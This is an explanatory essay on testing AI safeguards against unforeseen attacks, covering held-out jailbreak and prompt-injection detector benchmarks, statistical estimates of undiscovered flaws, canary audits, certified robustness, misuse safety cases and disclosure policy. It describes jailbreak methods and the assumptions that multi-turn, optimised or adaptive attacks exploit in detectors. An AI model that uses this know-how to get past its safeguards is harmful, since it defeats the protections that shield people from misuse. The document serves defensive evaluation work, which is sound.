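Evaluators can estimate how a defence will cope with unfamiliar attacks by hiding some attacks from its developers and using them only in the final test. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) did this for image models in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 models, each to resist one of eight attacks, at various strengths, and reserved six of the attacks as "unforeseen". Four of the six were new: artificial fog, artificial snow, striped visual noise, and changes made within the JPEG image-compression format.

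Some attacks are much stronger than others, so the researchers put the results on a common scale. They added up a model's accuracy at six strengths of an attack, divided the total by the sum of the best accuracies that training against that attack could achieve, and multiplied by 100. A model that scores 100 is as robust to the attack as if its developers had known to train against it.

The most common form of training limits how far the attack may shift any single colour value. These are the results for models trained with different limits:

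| Largest shift used in training (steps out of 255) | Score against the same kind of attack | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rose as the limit increased to 4 steps. Between 4 and 16 steps, the usual score rose by 17 points while the unforeseen score fell by nearly 5. A developer who looked only at the usual test would have chosen the model trained with 16 steps, which was less robust to unforeseen attacks than the model trained with 4.

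Training worked better when it used changes limited instead by their overall size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The best model trained this way scored 50.7 on the unforeseen attacks, and training against both kinds of change at once raised this only to 50.9. Models trained against a particular attack scored above 80 on it, far higher than the best general training achieved.

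In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark, ImageNet-UA, to 19 attacks, with eight in the main test, and reported plain accuracy. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 1.6% of the attacked images correctly. Training it against small shifts in colour values raised this to 10.0%, and training against changes of limited overall size raised it to 13.9%. The best model reached 27.7%. Much of its accuracy came from training on a huge collection of ordinary images, which suggests that general progress in image recognition also helps against unfamiliar attacks.

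These averages treat the eight attacks as equally likely, but a real attacker would choose the one that works best. The ResNet-50 that averaged 13.9% scored 39.7% against the JPEG attack and 0.3% against one that overlays coloured polygons. Its robustness was therefore close to zero against an attacker who knew about both.

The attacks were also unforeseen only by the defenders, not by Kang and colleagues, so the benchmark measures how well a defence copes with known attack types that its developers ignored. The result is a useful proxy for robustness to attacks nobody has invented only if future attacks differ from today's roughly as fog differs from small shifts in colour.

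### Held-out tests for language models

For language models, the closest counterparts are tests of detectors that try to recognise malicious prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, plainly harmful requests and harmless text. A detector trained and tested on a mixture of all 18 had a 0.996 probability of rating a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the probability fell to 0.912.

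That drop means the detector ranked the two prompts wrongly in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%. Across detectors for four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The detectors had partly learned to recognise where a text came from. Six datasets contained only malicious text and five only harmless text, so a detector could score well by treating anything that resembled an office email as safe. A separate program identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time. Some of the drop may therefore reflect unfamiliar formatting more than unfamiliar attacks, though a detector that fails for either reason is of little use after release.

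Other held-out tests have found almost no drop. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Its developers held out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family with no false alarms. A defence called *AttentionSwitch* (2026) rejected 96.44% of attacks when trained only on plainly harmful requests, compared with 96.58% when its training also included two kinds of jailbreak.

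These results are encouraging, and the second suggests that the defence learned to recognise harmful requests instead of the tricks used to disguise them. But neither test included attackers who adapted to the defence. In the first, the harmless prompts also came from the same pool as those used in training. Fomin's results show that a detector can then appear to recognise a new family of attacks when it has only learned what the harmless prompts look like.

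The number of attack families held out also matters. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) held out 15 and reported a success rate for each, so readers could check whether any family still worked despite a low average.

### Testing on the future

Splitting attacks by date is a more natural way to hide some of them from a defender. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The test attacks did come after the training data, but the researchers partly simulated how often each one appeared, using votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks.

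Retraining the detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting that wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand. This worked because most new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the detector to recognise them and learn from the differences. It would fail for an entirely new type of jailbreak, because the detector would label it harmless and then be retrained on that mistake.

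Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that judges prompts by their effects. It separates the reusable part of a suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches that part to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. At the same rate of false alarms, this system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. But it was better at catching computer-generated attacks that looked nothing like the training data. The system can only catch an attack that is already in use, so it can shorten the time a new type goes unnoticed but can't help the evaluator before release.

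### Good–Turing: how likely is something new?

Evaluators can also use the pattern of what they found to estimate what they missed. Ecologists do this when they estimate how many species a survey has overlooked. Alan Turing devised one of the standard formulas during the Second World War while working on the Enigma codes, and I. J. Good published it in 1953:

chance that the next success is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of successes

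Suppose a red team records 200 successful attacks and sorts them into types, and 12 of the types appear only once. The chance that the next success will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%.

This is because exactly 12 of the 200 attacks are the only ones of their type. If the attacks had arrived in a random order, there would have been a 6% chance that the last was one of these 12, and so of a type not seen in the other 199. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls the other 94% sample coverage. The red team may still have found far fewer than 94% of all types, because hundreds of rare ones could together make up the missing 6%.

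Böhme applied this idea to software in *STADS* (2018). Programmers often look for bugs with a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme treats each kind of behaviour the inputs trigger as a species, so the Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next input will trigger a new kind.

The Good–Turing formula still works when the tester has found no errors. An unseen error would be a new species, so the chance of finding one can't exceed the chance of finding anything new, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. Suppose 10,000 prompts produce no harmful replies, and 25 kinds of reply appear only once. The next prompt then has at most about a 0.25% chance of producing a harmful reply. The rule of three gives a tighter bound here, 0.03%, but the Good–Turing figure also indicates whether more testing of the same kind is likely to find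 anything new.

Both figures are rough. In the first example, another sample of 200 attacks could easily have contained 8 or 16 types seen once instead of 12, which would give an estimate of 4% or 8%. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) notes that the Good–Turing estimate is right on average but can vary widely between samples.

The estimate also depends on how the evaluator defines a type. If every different wording counts as its own type, each of the 200 attacks is a new type and the formula gives 100%. With only three broad types, each seen dozens of times, it gives zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes the same trade-off for machine learning systems in general: finer categories capture more of the differences that matter but leave fewer examples in each category. Evaluators should therefore choose their categories before they see the results, ideally so that one fix would stop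 every attack in a category.

### Capture–recapture: how many flaws are left?

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch. Two red teams can estimate the total number of flaws in a model the same way, by counting how many flaws both teams found.

Suppose that one team finds 30 flaws and another finds 20, and that 12 are on both lists. These numbers are also invented. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it found 40% of all flaws, its 20 flaws imply a total of 50:

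total ≈ 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The teams have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different flaws, so about 12 remain.

The two searches in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* give a real but messy example. Against the prompt that encourages refusal, the first search broke 225 of the 300 attempts and the second broke 22, with 20 in common. This suggests that about 248 could be broken, and the searches had already broken 227 between them. Against the guard, they broke 9 and 58, with only 3 in common. This suggests that about 174 could be broken, although the searches had broken only 64. The second estimate is extremely uncertain, because an overlap of two instead of three would have raised it to 261. Still, the small overlap is a good reason to keep looking for ways past the guard.

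### When both estimates mislead

Both methods assume that testers work independently, or at least sample at random from the attacks that matter. Red teams rarely do either, because they read the same papers, use the same software and hire from the same small community.

Suppose the two teams with 30 and 20 flaws had used the same popular toolkit, and this raised the overlap from 12 to 18. The estimated total would fall to 33. The teams would have found 32 flaws between them and would conclude that only one was left, even though the overlap had risen only because they searched in the same places. Flaws that are easy for everyone to find also make the estimate too low. If the teams instead divide the work, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

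Copying also distorts the Good–Turing estimate. If members of a red team share successful attacks during the test, many attack types that would have appeared once will appear several times. The 12 types seen once might fall to 3, and the estimated chance of something new would drop from 6% to 1.5% even though no one had explored further.

Attackers who look for what the testers missed are a deeper problem. A fuzzer keeps generating inputs in much the same way, so its past discoveries predict its next ones fairly well. But a developer who learns of 38 flaws will fix them, and attackers will then concentrate on the remaining 12. The 6% figure is an estimate of how often another attack from the same red team would be of a new type. For an attacker who knows that the old types no longer work, the rate could be close to 100%.

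The estimates are therefore more useful as warnings than as reassurance. A red team that still finds a new type in every ten successful attacks clearly hasn't finished. When it stops finding new types, the model may have no other flaws, or the team may have run out of ideas. The best way to find out is to have a second team test the model with different methods.

### Audits with planted examples

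Ordinary tests measure robustness only on the images in the test set. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) plant cases, which they call canaries, where a defence is likely to be weak. They use these to examine the model itself, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had planted weaknesses to check whether an attack was strong enough.

The audit has three steps:

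1. Before training, the auditor chooses about 1% of the training images and gives each a wrong label. A photograph of a cat, say, now carries the label "dog". The auditor prefers images that a similar model finds hard to tell apart from the wrong class.
2. The developer trains the model with its usual defence. The auditor then keeps only the canaries for which the model has learned the wrong label.
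3. For each one, the auditor searches for a small allowed change to the image that makes the model answer "cat" again.

If a tiny change restores the true label, the model's behaviour around that image is fragile. Jung and Szyller audited three versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255:

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Success rate of an ordinary attack | Canaries restored |
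|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

TRADES differed from the other two defences in the audit, although the ordinary figures for all three were nearly identical. For standard adversarial training, half of the allowed change was enough to restore 61% of the learned canaries.

A canary is a wrong answer surrounded by correctly labelled images of the same kind, so pushing the model back to the truth may be easier than pushing it away from the truth. The 91% figure therefore does not mean that attackers could break the model 91% of the time. The researchers' own comparison supports this. When they chose the images and wrong labels for TRADES at random, they could still restore 52% of the canaries, while the ordinary attack succeeded 39% of the time. About half of the gap for TRADES appears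 even without searching for weak spots.

Only someone who can retrain the model can run this audit, and the wrong labels slightly reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. The audit also tests only one type of attack. It can reveal weak spots that don't show up in an average, but not whether the model resists fog, cropping or any other change outside the limit on colour values.

### What a proof covers

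For some image models, evaluators can prove that no attack of a specified kind will work. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. If *p* is more than one half, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the answer:

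radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share *p* of its area to the left. If σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The radius measures the overall size of the change, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the attacker tries to move the cloud until fewer than half of the copies get the right label. In the worst case for the defender, all the wrongly labelled copies lie beyond a flat boundary on one side. If 10% of the cloud is beyond that boundary, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the image 0.3 towards the boundary, about 75% of the copies still get the right label. The share falls to one half only when the image has moved the full 0.64.

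In practice the system has to estimate *p* from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the right label, a cautious estimate of *p* is about 0.88, which shrinks the radius to about 0.6. The guarantee then has a small, stated chance of being wrong. Jung and Szyller also cite earlier work showing that rounding errors in computer arithmetic can let an attacker violate a guarantee that is mathematically correct.

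Within the radius, the proof covers every method of attack, including methods nobody has invented, so it is much stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks. But it covers only the specified kind of change. Shifting all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by three steps out of 255 uses up the 0.64 radius, and the usual limit of eight steps allows an overall change of up to 1.74. Turning a photograph slightly or cropping a logo can change many values by far more, so the proof offers no protection against the phishers' tricks described earlier.

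The protection is also uneven, so an average radius is a poor guide to the least protected images. When Jung and Szyller applied their audit to randomized smoothing, the average guaranteed radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. They never restored a canary's true label within its guaranteed radius, so the proofs held.

A proof of a chatbot's robustness would need an equally precise list of what the attacker may do. Developers can write one for a narrow attack, such as changing at most three words of a request, but not for jailbreaks in general.

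### Can experts anticipate new types of attack?

Of these methods, only expert reasoning can say anything before release about types of attack that nobody has tried. An expert doesn't need to invent a working attack to see where a defence is exposed. Every defence assumes something about its attackers, and an expert can ask what would happen if the assumption were false. Piet and colleagues, for example, state four assumptions about the attacks their detector will face:

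| Assumption | Type of attack that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The attack arrives in one message | One spread over a conversation |
| A person wrote it | One that a program has optimised |
| The same jailbreak works for many requests | One written for a single request |
| The attacker doesn't know about the detector | One adapted to the detector |

All four types on the right are already known, but the same reasoning can also predict attacks that nobody has tried. Someone who noticed that a filter reads only one message at a time could have predicted that it would miss attacks spread across a conversation, before any red team tried one. The search attack that beat MELON also exploited an assumption in the defense, which was that an injected instruction would make the agent act the same way in both of its runs.

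This kind of reasoning works best for defences with a clear mechanism. A model trained to refuse harmful requests relies on whatever it happened to learn, and nobody can list every assumption its refusals depend on. The reasoning is also better at finding weaknesses than at predicting when attackers will exploit them. An expert may be right that a filter can't handle conversations and still have no idea whether attackers will take advantage of this next month or in three years.

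Experts also share blind spots with benchmark writers, because they are often the same people. Research on image models concentrated for years on small changes to colour values. When Kang and colleagues wanted a varied set of other attacks, they found so few suitable ones that they had to create four. Specialists who had worked on image models during those years would probably have produced a detailed list of possible attacks that consisted mostly of small colour changes.

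Automated search can also miss types of attack. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes an attacking model that searches for new jailbreak strategies, starting from ideas that GPT-4o extracted from a large collection of research papers on jailbreaks. After one round of training, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against a defence called RR. In the earlier comparison with human red teamers, the best standard automated attack succeeded against RR only 5.4% of the time. The two tests differed, but the result suggests that recombining published ideas can be very effective. It is weaker evidence that the attacker can find types of attack whose basic idea is absent from the literature.

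Evaluators can reduce the overlap by asking people who know other kinds of deception, such as fraud investigators or specialists in attacks on ordinary software. They can also have experts write their lists separately before any discussion. If two panels with different backgrounds produce very different lists, both have probably missed a lot. If the lists match, they may be complete, or the panels may just share the same education. Capture–recapture fails in the same way when red teams share a toolkit.

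There seems to be little direct evidence about how often experts foresee new types of attack. Held-out benchmarks don't measure this, since their designers already know the hidden attacks. The record on forecasting AI progress and misuse gives no reason to assume that experts would be good at predicting attacks. A developer could start to measure this by asking experts, before each release, which types of attack will beat the model within a year and how likely each one is. A year later, the developer could compare those predictions with the attacks that its monitoring had caught and that outsiders had reported. The comparison would leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so it would probably overstate the experts' accuracy, but it would show how many of the new types of attack found that year at least one expert had predicted.

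## Deciding from tests and expert estimates together

An evaluator may end up with an attack success rate, a record of how many hours a jailbreak took, several experts' views about attackers and a list of what nobody tested. The developer then has to decide whether to release the model. One way to base that decision on the evidence is to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting.

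### The misuse safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Its developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the chatbot adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. The argument covers only novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts must separately judge that the chatbot would not add too much risk in any other way.

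The developer builds the case in five steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. The team building the safeguards does not see them.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the chatbot would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time spent evading the safeguards.
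3. The developer tests account bans separately, because real bans would keep interrupting the red team. Red-teamers learn when they would have lost an account, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one. A second red team measures that time, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the red team cannot use.
4. Experts estimate how many novices will try each year, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do.
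5. An "uplift model" combines the curves and the estimates into a figure for added risk.

The uplift model compares two situations:

added risk = risk with the safeguarded chatbot − risk without the chatbot

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average chance of success depends on how long people persist, and safeguards reduce it by making the work take longer. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and would make one every three hours if there were no safeguards. The work takes 300 hours. If the red team's curves show that getting past the safeguards for 100 requests takes 40 hours, the model gives the novice the same chance of success after 340 hours as an unguarded chatbot would give after 300. (The published formula for the risk without the chatbot uses the success curve for the unguarded chatbot, which seems to be a misprint.)

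Only one of the seven inputs comes directly from attacking the chatbot:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Measured by the red team |
| Chance of success with the unguarded chatbot, after a given time | Judged by experts, using tests of what the chatbot can do |
| Requests a novice makes per hour | Judged by experts, using the same tests |
| Chance of success without the chatbot, after a given time | Judged by experts |
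| Time that novices are willing to spend | Judged by experts |
| Number of attempts per year | Judged by experts |
| Damage per success | Judged by experts |

Even the measured input relies on judgement, because experts have to decide whether the requests are representative and whether the red-teamers are at least as good at evading safeguards as real novices. Clymer and colleagues try to ensure the second by hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them for success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company.

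### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 people consider a harmful project, and the share willing to spend at least *t* hours on it is exp(−*t*/200), so the average person gives up after 200 hours. The project takes 500 hours without the chatbot and 300 with it, and 10% of those who finish succeed. Without the chatbot, the expected number of successes per year is:

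100 × exp(−500/200) × 0.10 = 0.82

The table repeats the calculation for different safeguards, and then for people who persist for 400 hours on average instead of 200. The added successes are calculated before rounding.

| Situation | Hours needed | Successes if people persist for 200 hours | Added by the chatbot | Successes if people persist for 400 hours | Added by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
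| No chatbot | 500 | 0.82 | – | 2.87 | – |
| Chatbot without safeguards | 300 | 2.23 | 1.41 | 4.72 | 1.86 |
| Safeguards that add 40 hours | 340 | 1.83 | 1.01 | 4.27 | 1.41 |
| Safeguards that add 150 hours | 450 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 3.25 | 0.38 |

The added risk depends heavily on the red team's result. Safeguards that add 150 hours remove about five sixths of that risk, while safeguards that add 40 hours remove less than a third. The risk also depends on the experts' estimate of how long people persist. If they persist for 400 hours, the chatbot with the 40-hour safeguards adds as much risk as the unguarded chatbot would if they persisted for 200. A developer with a limit of 0.3 added successes per year would release the chatbot with the 150-hour safeguards under the first estimate and hold it back under the second.

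Attacks on the chatbot cannot settle which estimate is right, but the developer may not need to know, because slightly stronger safeguards would make the disagreement irrelevant. To stay within the limit, the safeguards must add about 138 hours if people persist for 200 hours on average, and about 160 if they persist for 400. Adding 161 hours would be enough for any average, provided that persistence follows the same type of curve. If people give up very quickly, hardly anyone finishes even with the chatbot's help, and if they are extremely patient, most would finish without it.

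Other judgements do not cancel out this way. If 200 people try each year instead of 100, all the risks double. The uplift model also assumes releasing the chatbot does not change how many people try. If the release led another 50 people to try, the chatbot with 150 hours of safeguards would add 0.76 successes instead of 0.23.

Averaging the red team's results can also hide much of the risk. Suppose half of all novices can get past the safeguards immediately, and the other half would need 300 hours. The average is still 150 hours, but the second group would do better without the chatbot. The first group faces no barrier, so the chatbot adds half of 1.41, or about 0.71 successes. That is three times as many as when everyone needs 150 hours, which is a good reason to keep a separate curve for each red-teamer.

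Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, though they think developers can choose more cautious versions. They call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but consider it better than no model. Like other expert estimates, it is mainly useful for showing which disagreements would change the decision.

### When tests and experts disagree

If an expert says that nobody will get past a filter and a red-teamer then does, the developer should believe the red-teamer. Someone should repeat the attack on the version the developer plans to release and check the model's answers by hand. If the attack still works, the expert's confidence is no longer evidence that the filter will hold.

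The expert may still have a useful argument about how much the successful attack matters. Perhaps the model's answers would not help a novice, or the attack requires more resources than the assumed attacker has. The developer should judge such arguments against the threat model it wrote before testing.

A clean test deserves less deference. Suppose an expert points out that a filter reads only one message at a time, and puts the chance of a serious weakness at 30%. The red team finds nothing. How much that should reassure the developer depends on the chance, *d*, that the test would have found the weakness if it existed:

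remaining probability = 0.3 × (1 − *d*) / (0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7)

If the red team sent only single messages, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 30%. If the test had a 50% chance of finding the weakness, the probability falls to 18%. If it had a 95% chance, the probability falls to 2%. A clean test can therefore resolve a concern only if it was likely to expose the weakness that the expert described.

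Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help people create biological weapons. The companies did this without requiring proof that anyone had used a model in this way.

This rule could let anyone block a release by raising a vague worry. An expert should therefore have to describe how the attack would work, who could carry it out and what test result would remove the concern. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. If nobody can test a serious concern before the planned release, the developer can delay, add a safeguard against that attack, or give access only to users it has vetted.

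Even after an attack succeeds, people still have to judge how strongly to respond. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave write that an alleged jailbreak, limited to a narrow set of cyber tasks, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic and several other companies then published a shared scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It is much better to agree on such a scale in advance than to argue about severity after a break, when the developer has a product to protect and officials are under pressure to act.

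### Minimum standards

A minimum standard makes most of these estimates unnecessary. A regulator could require every chatbot with dangerous abilities to withstand a given red team for 100 hours, without estimating how many attackers exist or how long they will persist. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, and companies would know what they had to build.

However, the same floor can permit very different levels of risk. In the worked example, safeguards that add 100 hours leave 0.53 added successes per year if people persist for 200 hours, and 0.81 if they persist for 400. A floor also becomes outdated as attackers' tools improve, and some developers may stop improving their safeguards once they meet it.

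According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's early policy defined levels of capability and listed the safeguards each level required, and the company promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still sets a minimum standard for some safeguards. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, the company commits to filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers".

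That commitment is useful because outsiders can refer to a real system with a public test record. But a universal jailbreak defeated an early version of those classifiers in the public challenge described earlier, so matching them would not make a model secure. Checking the commitment would also require a measure of robustness that allows a fair comparison, such as the number of serious weaknesses per thousand queries.

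The UK AI Security Institute also favours thresholds, but wants to connect them to risk. Its paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds on measured effectiveness would make release decisions more transparent. A regulator could combine the two approaches by using an uplift model to choose the floor, then asking companies only to show that they meet it. In the worked example, the floor would be 161 hours. Experts would need to review the floor regularly, but each company would not have to repeat the whole argument for every release.

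### What official bodies and companies ask for

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), the UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent, including which attackers they have in mind, and describe the safeguards. Developers should then gather evidence, plan regular reassessment and explain in writing why all this is enough. The evidence can come from red teams, static tests or automated attacks, and the institute advises having outsiders gather or review it. In October 2026 the institute set out which technical practices it considers most urgent and how it will work with industry to develop them.

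The EU has gone further with a code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's obligations apply either way. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those obligations since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta refused to sign the code, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that it said went far beyond the Act.

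Companies that sign the code must test their safeguards under attack, in as much depth as their safety argument requires. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the misusers who worry the company. Companies must also involve qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside testers can use different methods and show whether a developer's conclusions still hold.

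The code is looser about expert judgement. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate" or as a range of percentages. The code mentions expert panels only as one of several ways to gather background information. It requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including how accurate similar past assessments were. Still, a company could comply without publishing a figure that later events might prove wrong.

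| | Tests | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| UK principles (voluntary) | Red teams, static tests or automated attacks, with outside involvement | A statement of which attackers matter, and a written case that the safeguards are sufficient |
| EU code (voluntary route to complying with the law) | Tests under attack that match relevant misusers' abilities, with independent evaluators in most cases | An estimate of probability and severity, in words or numbers, with a safety margin |
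| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (the company's own) | Red teams, bounties and intelligence about threats, plus a floor for filters | Published reports on overall risk, and a "strong argument" for safety as the standard recommended to the whole industry |

At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and notes that every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds. Tests of what a model can do therefore often determine when a company needs stronger safeguards, but deciding whether those safeguards are strong enough requires a different kind of evidence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account. It therefore matters whether a framework contains a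 promise or only an intention.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard for known types of weapons but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

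Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and says third parties should ideally decide. According to its record of changes, in April 2026 the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is a real check, though weaker than having a regulator choose the reviewers.

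### Keeping a claim up to date

A safety case that is sound at release can be wrong a month later, because many more people can attack the model once it is public, and one of them may share a jailbreak that the red team missed. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer keep testing throughout the model's life. Red-teamers search the internet for new methods and may buy jailbreaks on black markets with a novice's budget. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

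A one-month deadline can be enough because people need time to make use of a jailbreak. In the worked example, someone who starts on the day a jailbreak defeats all the safeguards has 300 hours of work to do, or seven and a half weeks at 40 hours a week. People who are already halfway through could finish sooner. Clymer and colleagues simulated many such cases with illustrative inputs and found that the risk took about three months to exceed the limit. They stress that the one-month deadline is arbitrary. It would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause serious harm in a few days, and they leave that problem unsolved.

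The EU code requires companies to list, before release, the foreseeable conditions under which their argument would no longer hold. They must update their report if one of these conditions occurs, if the model changes materially or if a serious incident undermines the argument. For their most capable models, they must normally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role.

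Bounties can bring in attacks that a developer's own staff would miss, but only if outsiders can report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies accepted reports on chemical, biological and nuclear risks only from researchers they had admitted to a bounty programme, and both required a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

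Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a jailbreak before the company fixes it could help criminals. But Anthropic's agreement for this bounty also bars researchers from disclosing jailbreaks it has already fixed without its permission. A reader who sees no published breaks therefore cannot tell whether researchers found none or could not talk about them. Developers also grade the severity of submissions themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to grade them low.

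Anthropic has shown that a more open system is possible. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with the company, though the company doesn't pay for reports. The EU code also protects independent evaluators who follow a company's disclosure procedure. Except in unusual cases, the company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This rule is part of the arrangements for evaluators the company selects, so it may not help an ordinary bounty hunter.

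Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company and publish how long each fix took. An organisation in the United States has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released a tool that sends the organisation reports about AI. The main obstacle, according to AI Frontiers, is that companies have to choose to respond. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing such problems takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

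### When testers have only days

Developers can keep testing a model after release, but they need enough evidence to release it. Some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers who complain risk losing it.

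Short tests cannot measure strong safeguards. If red-teamers each spend three eight-hour days on a model and fail to break its safeguards, they have shown at most that the safeguards add 24 hours. In the worked example, that would leave up to 1.16 added successes per year. The developer might believe the true delay is 150 hours and the added risk only 0.23, but the difference would rest on extrapolation. Hiring ten times as many people for three days would not solve this, because attackers' hours aren't interchangeable. Even Anthropic's public challenge would have ended with a clean result if it had stopped after five days.

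The EU code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. That is about 160 working hours per person, which must also cover designing the test, fixing faults and analysing the results. Even a tester who gets all 20 days may therefore be unable to confirm that safeguards delay an attacker by 150 hours. A developer that cannot wait longer should claim only the delay its testers have measured. It can also release the model to vetted users first, while the red team continues testing.
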